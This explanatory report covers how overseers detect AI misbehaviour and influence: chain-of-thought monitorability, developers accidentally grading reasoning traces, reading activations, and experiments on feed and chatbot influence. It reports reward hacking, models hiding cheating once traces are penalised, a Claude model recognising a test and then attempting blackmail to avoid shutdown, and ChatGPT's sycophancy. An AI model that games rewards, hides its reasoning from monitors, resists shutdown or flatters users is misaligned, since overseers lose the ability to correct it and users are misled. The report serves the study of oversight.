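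A trace can also contain things that the final output leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, attributes this to how developers train reasoning models. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so training puts little pressure on the trace to look good. When models exploited flaws in their training tasks, their traces often revealed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Traces can also include remarks that a situation looks like a test, which tell overseers that good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

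### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces may be informative. Models cannot do some tasks without writing down intermediate steps, and they tend to write down their reasoning on other tasks even when they don't need to.

Language models need to write out long calculations because of the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. To choose each token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed series of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can do one step of a calculation. A model with 100 layers could then do 100 steps, each depending on the last, before it had to write something. For a calculation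 of 1,000 such steps, it would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead, would take extensive reasoning. When a model writes this reasoning out, people can usually read it because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

However, a model's written reasoning may leave out the incriminating part, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a patient's file, take very little reasoning. As models become able to do more reasoning within their layers, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. Overseers therefore have good reason to intervene when a trace states a harmful plan, but a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence of safety, especially on an easy task.

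A model's tendency to write down reasoning when it does not need to is even less dependable. For example, a training penalty on long traces could lead a model to skip important steps. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of reading traces so far depends on this tendency.

### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's written reasoning matches the mechanisms that produced its answer. Written reasoning is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the behaviour they care about.

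Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice physics question and adds, "I think it's C." A model that would otherwise have chosen B now chooses C, and its reasoning trace contains only a physics argument for C. The trace is unfaithful because it omits the user's remark, which changed the answer. A reader can still use the trace to predict that the model will answer C, but cannot tell that the model defers to users' opinions. So a trace can be monitorable for one purpose but not another, and omissions matter even when everything in it is accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because their traces omit key factors.

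Overseers rarely need a complete explanation of how a model reached its answer. If an agent has access to a bank account, its overseer needs to know whether the agent is about to send money because of instructions it read on a website. One sentence of the agent's written reasoning can show this, even if the rest is incomplete.

### How researchers test traces

Most tests of faithfulness use a perturbation. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, then count how often the trace mentions the hint when it changed the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of this kind in 2025, which Korbak and colleagues cite as evidence that traces are incomplete. In another, described in *Lie to Me*, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That test used only one type of hint, a suggestion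 that invites agreement with the user, and one set of multiple-choice questions.

Researchers can also cut the trace short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed. A third approach, which needs no hints or edits, is to ask whether river A is longer than river B, and then whether B is longer than A. If the model says yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, it probably reached at least one answer in another way and used the argument to justify it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for such inconsistencies on standard questions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

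Hint tests can make reasoning traces look less useful than they are for hard tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so a trace that omits the hint is weak evidence about tasks the model cannot do without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues criticise existing tests for not separating these two kinds of task and for mostly using simple questions and answers.

OpenAI's test suite of December 2025 measures monitorability directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which used six of its evaluations on 12 models, describes the design. A separate monitor reads the trace and some background to the task, but not the final answer. The suite has three kinds of test:

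- Intervention tests compare answers with and without an outside influence, such as a hint. The monitor judges from the trace whether the influence affected the answer.
- Process tests check whether the trace contains the steps needed to solve a problem, for example the theorems behind the solution to a physics question.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict some feature of the final response.

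For the outcome-property tests, the score is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of cases with the feature that the monitor catches, and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 40% scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A monitor that flags every case catches 100% but clears none, so it scores zero.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score for interventions, which accounts for a model sometimes succeeding without help. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. At least 60 of every 80 successes with the hint, or 75%, are due to it. If the monitor attributes 45% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Scores above 1 count as 1. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would therefore score 1, so the formula needs a separate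 check for false alarms.

The same study compares monitors that see only the trace, only the actions, or everything. This comparison matters because a trace is worth reading only if it reveals something the actions don't.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run, in which a language model rates each trace for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer). These ratings could show when traces are becoming unreadable or leaving out steps. But a clear, complete argument that the model made up after reaching its answer could score well on both.

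OpenAI has since released data and code for its suite, although some of the evaluations depend on private or restricted data. It has also added results to the system cards (safety reports) of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can therefore track monitorability from one model to the next, as long as the tests cover the kinds of behaviour that change.

### Why grading the trace can destroy its value

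Korbak and colleagues' second main argument is that the visibility traces provide is fragile, because it depends on how developers currently train and build models. The clearest threat is a reward based on the trace. Suppose a grader deducts points whenever a trace mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns the second, the traces look better while the behaviour stays the same, and overseers lose the evidence they would need to notice the cheating. The problem of partial observability in training then extends to the traces, which could have helped solve it.

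For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against letting graders score traces when it trains reasoning models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had scored traces anyway during reinforcement learning (RL) for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the error by checking past training runs. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

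Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood saw an early draft and had no major objections to OpenAI's measure of monitorability. The measure stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and graders' access to traces had no easily measured effect on their scores. Redwood concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

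The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood imagines that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those episodes, and that the grader marked it down only then. That would be 15 episodes in every million, too few to show up in the graders' average scores. Yet over a very large training run, they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change. Redwood tentatively puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects that traces would probably still reveal attempts at damaging actions. Overseers would mainly lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

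Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces. Oversight of training failed at both companies because the people responsible for training did not see in time which text the graders were reading.

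Training can still affect a model's reasoning traces even when graders never see them. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both its traces and its answers, so training the answers to look good can change the traces too. Longer training on outcomes alone may also cause the traces to drift away from readable English. Showing traces to users would let more people report problems, but it could also give companies a reason to train traces to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation for or against showing them to users.

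Supervising a model's reasoning directly might improve its behavior, and a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning traces in return for a large improvement. But less informative traces make it harder to check whether the improvement is real.

New model designs could reduce models' need to reason in writing. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which allows more reasoning to happen without text. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They worried mainly that other companies might follow OpenAI and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

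OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading traces.

### Reading a model's internal activations

One possible second source is a model's activations, the numbers it computes within its layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that turns activations into a list of words the model is disposed to write, then or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an example in which Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The sentence contained no arithmetic, but the method's word lists included "nine" and then "seven". Changing a model's activations can also change its answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs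 has, Claude answered 8, but it answered 6 after researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant".

Gurnee and colleagues also used the method to check a reassuring test result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its trace that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of traces that mentioned a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The traces had shown that the model recognised the test, and the intervention showed that this recognition was part of the reason it had not attempted blackmail.

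These results do not show that an overseer could rely on activations to catch every harmful plan, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim this. A behaviour that training has made automatic might not involve the patterns that the method reads. The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense to people. It also does not show how the concepts relate to each other. The word "fake" appeared both when Claude was inventing a software bug and when it recognised that someone had given it false search results. An overseer who saw only that word could not tell which was happening. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor with only black-box access could not use it.

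## Why is a feed's influence on its users hard to measure?

Even a complete view of a model's reasoning and activations would not show how a system affects its users, because those effects occur outside the system. A feed's influence on an outcome, such as an opinion or a mood, is the difference between that outcome under the feed and under a specified alternative. If a user would rate the opposing political party 30 out of 100 after a month on feed A and 35 after a month on feed B, A's influence relative to B is −5 points. Researchers can observe only one of these ratings for each user, so they compare groups of users randomly assigned to each feed.

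### How far can a platform steer people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, extend this difference to everything that a firm could do to its users. They define a firm's performative power in these terms:

performative power = the average distance between each participant's outcome now and their outcome after a change by the firm, for whichever change makes this average largest

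The investigator chooses the participants, the outcome, the set of possible changes and the way to measure distance. One of the paper's examples is the time that viewers of a video platform spend on radical content. Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of it a week. One change to the ranking would raise the second viewer to 25 minutes and leave the others alone, for an average distance of 1.7 minutes. Another would raise the first viewer to 25 minutes and cut the second to 5, for an average distance of 10 minutes. If the firm has only these two options, its performative power is the larger of the two average distances, 10 minutes, even though the second change leaves average viewing at 20 minutes.

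Hardt and colleagues wanted performative power to be a measure that competition authorities could use without first deciding which market a platform belongs to. A platform can earn more by predicting what people want or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict and sell. Its performative power sets an upper limit on what it can gain from steering. In their simple economic model, personalisation increases this power, while two competing firms with interchangeable services have none. A high value shows that a firm is able to steer people, but not that it has done so or that anyone would be worse off if it did.

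Estimating the effect of a single change gives a lower bound on a feed's influence, since some other change might have a larger effect. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this approach to measure the power of search engines. It started from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page.

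Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension called Powermeter, which randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches. It hid each page for about 40 milliseconds while it made the change, and showed the same arrangement if someone repeated a search. The researchers ignored each person's first four days, in case awareness of the study affected their behaviour, and kept 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

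Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.27 for these searches. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the page also showed advertisements and the box. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally rather than sampling at random, but the Commission had found a similar effect of a two-place move in British data.

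A search engine's influence is easy to measure because the outcome is a click, which the extension records within seconds. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that the arrangement of results in one search does not affect how the same person behaves in the next. This lets them treat each search as a separate trial, so 85 people provide tens of thousands of observations. They kept their changes small to protect this assumption, because the Commission's own experiment on Bing had stopped after a week when the results became noticeably worse. The assumption is much less plausible for a feed, because what people read today can change whom they follow, what they want and what they think tomorrow.

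### Compared with which feed?

Every feed influences its users, so researchers have no neutral feed to compare against. They usually use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, but this favours accounts that post often. They have also compared using a platform with leaving it, which can produce different results. In experiments on Facebook, people who deactivated their accounts in 2018 became less politically polarised, whereas a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation in 2020. Deactivation removes friends, news and advertisements along with the ranking, so it measures the influence of Facebook as a whole.

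Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, take as their ideal how a person's preferences would develop if that person could see and process everything available and choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in. Random selection removes the system's choices, but the feed still influences the person because it consists mostly of whatever is most common in the pool.

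A claim about a feed can therefore be correct for one baseline and wrong for another. If posts from news organisations are rarer in a ranked feed than in a chronological one, a critic can say that the algorithm demotes journalism. The company can reply that the chronological feed gives too much space to organisations that post all day. Both can accept the same measurement, because it doesn't establish which feed should be the standard.

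### Preferences that move with exposure

Judging a feed by how well it satisfies its users is also a problem, because the feed may have changed what satisfies them. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics assign no value to such changes. A system that completely overwrote a person's preferences would score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

They illustrate this with simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start with preferences near 130°. They are more predictable near two other directions, especially 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item only and another to maximise it over the long term. A third was also trained to maximise long-term engagement, but was given extra reward for choices that would have suited both users'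 initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The table gives the value of each recommender's choices according to three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

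The second recommender scores best on the engagement measure in the first column. But it had moved users away from their initial preferences and gathered them in one region of the circle, and what it showed them had no value by the standards they had at the start.

An operator could not make this table for real users, because preferences leave no direct record. Carroll and colleagues propose learning how preferences change from logs of what people saw and chose, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In their tests, a model trained this way ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the one that shifted users' preferences the most, putting the sum of its three scores at 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their simulation does not supply that measurement,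 because they designed it so that shifting users' preferences would benefit the recommender.

Not every shift in preferences is harmful. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender may be glad their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues treat unusual shifts as a reason to investigate, and warn against designing a system to keep people as they are.

### Influence on people outside the experiment

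A randomised experiment that compares people using different feeds on the same platform can miss influence that reaches both groups. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the example of a ranking algorithm that changes what users produce. The publishers and Spanish political parties that adapted to Facebook's formula are cases of this. If publishers write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, people with a chronological feed will see those posts too.

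Suppose ranking leads publishers to write angrier posts, which make everyone 3 points more hostile to the opposing party, and reading those posts in ranked order adds another point. An experiment that removes the ranking for some users would find an effect of only 1 point, because both groups would still read the angrier posts. Removing the ranking for everyone would eventually reduce hostility by 4 points. Assigning whole communities to different feeds would capture more of the effect, but not all of it, because publishers usually write for more than one community.

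A small trial can also miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that when millions of drivers use the same service, its traffic predictions shape the traffic. A trial that sent 1,000 drivers down a side street might find that they arrived sooner, but it would not reveal the jam that would form if everyone took the same detour.

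### Opposite effects that cancel

A feed can change almost everyone's opinions and still have an average effect of zero, for example if it makes half of its users 4 points more favourable to a policy and the other half 4 points less favourable. Performative power is 4 in this example, because it averages the size of each user's change, regardless of direction, but an experiment can only compare the averages of groups. A difference between those averages shows that the feed has influence, but the feed may still have influence when there is no difference.

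Researchers could look for a wider spread of opinion instead. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, 4-point shifts in opposite directions that are unrelated to where people started would raise it only to about 20.4. Detecting that reliably would take about 20,000 people in each group, compared with about 400 if everyone shifted 4 points in the same direction. Analysing subgroups separately, such as supporters of each party, is more practical if researchers know in advance which way each is likely to move.

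### Seven weeks on X

Taking a feed away does not reveal how it has influenced its users if that influence lasts after they stop seeing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, when users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. Because users could change the setting themselves, the researchers did not need the company's cooperation.

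Researchers recruited US participants through the polling firm YouGov, all of whom used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, they randomly assigned each participant to one of X's two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

The algorithmic feed had been the default, and 76% of participants were using it before the experiment. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. In one, some of the 1,206 people using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the other, some of the 3,759 people using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The rest of each group kept the feed they had.

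In the second survey, 85.38% of respondents said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for people who installed a browser extension, and found a compliance rate of 89.15%. Their main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. This keeps the two groups comparable but tends to understate the effect of actually using a feed. Estimates for those who said they had complied were very similar.

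| Outcome after seven weeks | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative positions on policy and current events, combined index | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
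| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |

Points are percentage points. All the effects of switching on are larger than chance would usually produce, and none of the effects of switching off are. The group for switching off was three times as large, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference.

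An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for one person. If the index follows a bell curve, an effect of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary by the University of St. Gallen, one of the researchers' institutions, suggests that political identity may take much longer than several weeks to change. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

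### Why did switching off the algorithm change so little?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts that a participant would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

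People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists, which also changed their chronological feeds. If they had switched back to the chronological setting, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% higher than for people who never left it. This estimate comes from the small group that ran the extension at the end of the study, so the exact figure is uncertain.

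Long-time users of the algorithmic feed had probably made such choices before the experiment began. When they switched the algorithm off, they still followed the same accounts and saw posts from them. In control theory terms, the list of followed accounts is part of the state, and changing the feed setting changes only the input. An overseer who tested X's influence by switching off the algorithm would conclude that the algorithm had no influence.

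This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participants switched the algorithm on and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A group that used the algorithm for seven weeks and then returned to the chronological feed would give a clearer answer.

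The results also cover only one platform in one summer. The researchers could not tell whether X changed its algorithm during those weeks, and less active users would probably have shown smaller effects.

### The 2020 Meta experiments

The same mechanism might explain why an earlier and larger study found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed and left a control group with the normal algorithm. Those on the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Like the experiment on X that found no effect, this study switched the algorithm off, so it provides little evidence of how the algorithm had affected these users when they first encountered it.

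Meta, which owns both platforms, funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, according to University College Dublin. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta said it had no power to restrict the findings, but that it was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. Meta's cooperation let the researchers change the feeds of real users without relying on them to keep to a setting, but it also left Meta in charge of the algorithm used for comparison.

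Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that this algorithm changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its news feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views on the normal feed that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

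Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. The emergency changes may account for part of that gap. If they caused the entire 24% fall, applied from election day on 3 November to the end of the experiment, and did not affect the chronological feed, then by a rough calculation the share on the algorithmic feed would still have been lower without them, but only by about 32%.

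Bagchi and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their estimate. The two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and cover periods that do not match exactly. A surge of misinformation around the election might also make the later fall look larger. Their estimate compares periods, not randomised groups, so it cannot show how much of the fall the emergency changes caused. The exact timing and effects of most of these changes are not public.

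Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and they published a letter replying to the criticism. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the study, that the company had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

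The criticism is strongest for the finding about untrustworthy content, because the emergency changes directly affected that content. The finding about political attitudes may still be right, but it partly concerns an algorithm that Meta had temporarily restrained. Random assignment could not keep the feed constant, so researchers who don't control the feed need a dated record of every major change to it to know what they measured.

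### Moving hostile posts up and down

A third design lets researchers control the ranking themselves. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered posts on X. Each time a participant loaded the algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted the batch of 35 posts that X sent and passed the text to the researchers' server, where a language model picked out the political posts. The server then raised, lowered or left in place the posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, depending on the participant's group.

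The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. Those who saw less of the hostile content felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more of it felt about 2 points colder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compare this to about three years of change in US polarisation. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that participants could not notice the reranking, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

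Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, but the two results are compatible. Switching on X's algorithm changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, news and activist content, and some of these changes may offset others. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and held the rest of the feed roughly constant. Their experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings towards the other party, but not how much hostility X's own algorithm adds, because every participant was using that algorithm.

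An overseer can use the two designs to answer different questions. For a regulator who wants to know whether people would hold different opinions without X's algorithm, the closest available test is to switch the algorithm on for people who have not used it. A developer deciding what to repair needs to know which kind of post has which effect, and reranking is more useful for that. Both experiments were too short to show slow changes, and neither could capture what happens when publishers adapt. Piccardi and colleagues' extension also worked only in desktop browsers, so it could not change what participants saw in the phone app.

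### Asking users what happened to them

All of these political experiments depended on surveys, because opinions and feelings do not appear in a platform's logs. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that giving researchers everything platforms record would not change this. She imagines a log that shows a user receiving a series of videos about body image at 11 p.m. The log would be the same whether the user had sought them out or slid into a harmful spiral.

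Stravato Emes proposes collecting brief, frequent reports from users in daily life, as researchers in clinical psychology and public health have done since the 1990s. A phone might prompt people several times a day to report how they feel and what they have been doing. Regulators could compare the answers with the platform's records of what the system delivered. She thinks EU regulators could accept such evidence under current law. She also wants the people affected to help produce the evidence, instead of leaving this to companies and specialists.

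Frequent reports have advantages over a single survey at the end. People do not have to remember how they felt weeks ago, and random errors partly cancel. If one report on a 100-point scale has a random error of 15 points, the average of 56 reports, four a day for two weeks, has an error of about 2. Reports can also link a reaction to particular content. In the study of divisive content on Twitter, people reported how they felt about each political side after each post. Posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking left them more positive about their own side and more negative about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. But a reaction to one post may fade within minutes, and these answers do not show whether any lasting change followed.

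The proposal's main weakness is that self-reports do not show what caused a feeling. If people report more distress after long sessions, the videos may have upset them, or they may have watched for longer because they were already upset. Reports from before the session would help, but an argument at home could still explain both the mood and the viewing. Stravato Emes treats a rise in distress after viewing as evidence of impact, but the rise alone shows only an association, as a platform would quickly point out in an enforcement case.

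People can report how they feel more reliably than they can report what influenced them. A participant on X might accurately state an opinion about Ukraine without knowing that the feed affected it. Researchers should therefore ask participants about their feelings and opinions, and design the study to identify the cause. Repeated questions can also change what they measure, since someone who has to rate their mood after every session may start to watch less. Volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer, and participants who want a company punished may exaggerate. Averaging 56 reports does not remove a bias they all share. Stravato Emes argues for the method but does not present a trial of it on a platform.

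Researchers could test whether the feed causes what people report by combining self-reports with random changes to the feed. An extension could move body-image videos down on randomly chosen days, and researchers could compare each person's reports on those days with the same person's reports on other days. Each person would provide many observations, so the study would need far fewer people. As in the Powermeter experiment, researchers would have to assume that effects don't carry over, in this case from one day to the next. That may be reasonable for a passing mood, but changes in opinions and followed accounts, like those found on X, would carry over into the comparison days and make the feed's influence look smaller than it is.

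## How can the influence of a chatbot on its users be detected?

Researchers can study a feed's influence by ranking the same post higher for one group of people than for another. They can't do this with a chatbot, because it writes each reply in response to what one person has just typed, so two users seldom see the same text. Chatbot conversations are also private. Anyone can read the angrier posts that result when publishers adapt to a feed, but only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot's advice about a marriage.

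The overseer of a chatbot has an advantage over the overseer of a feed, because people tell a chatbot what they believe, what they plan to do and sometimes what happened when they did it, while a feed's log contains clicks and watch times. Users' approval is less informative, because they may like the influence that harms them. Someone who asks whether a quarrel was their fault may well prefer to hear that it wasn't, and a company that measures approval will then score the flattering answer higher.

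### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the missing film in the recommender, testing one component at a time did not reveal their combined effect.

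OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. The results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

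OpenAI went ahead because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests compared thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the test was a poor check on a model that the company had just trained to earn thumbs-ups. Useful and flattering answers can both earn a thumbs-up, so higher approval could not show which had become more common.

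The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that users started noticing ChatGPT agreeing with prompts that deserved some pushback, and that two writers collected examples. One person can easily mistake flattery for a fair verdict on a good idea, but the pattern is easier to see across many people's conversations. OpenAI was also monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

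OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin" and likened the fuller second account to a good postmortem of a service outage. In that account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Neither account gives figures for the A/B results or the rise in sycophancy, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was.

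### What 1.5 million conversations show

A provider can search its conversations for harmful patterns instead of relying on users' approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

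A transcript rarely shows someone's real values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", then grouped similar cases and summarized each group. The researchers worked from these ratings and summaries without reading the conversations.

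The table combines their results with the rounded rates in Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column counts conversations in which the user's words, such as expressions of regret, suggested that the distortion had actually happened.

| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
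| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes cases with moderate potential, so it can exceed the one before it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Reality distortion came most often from the model validating what users already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately, with some writing "It wasn't me".

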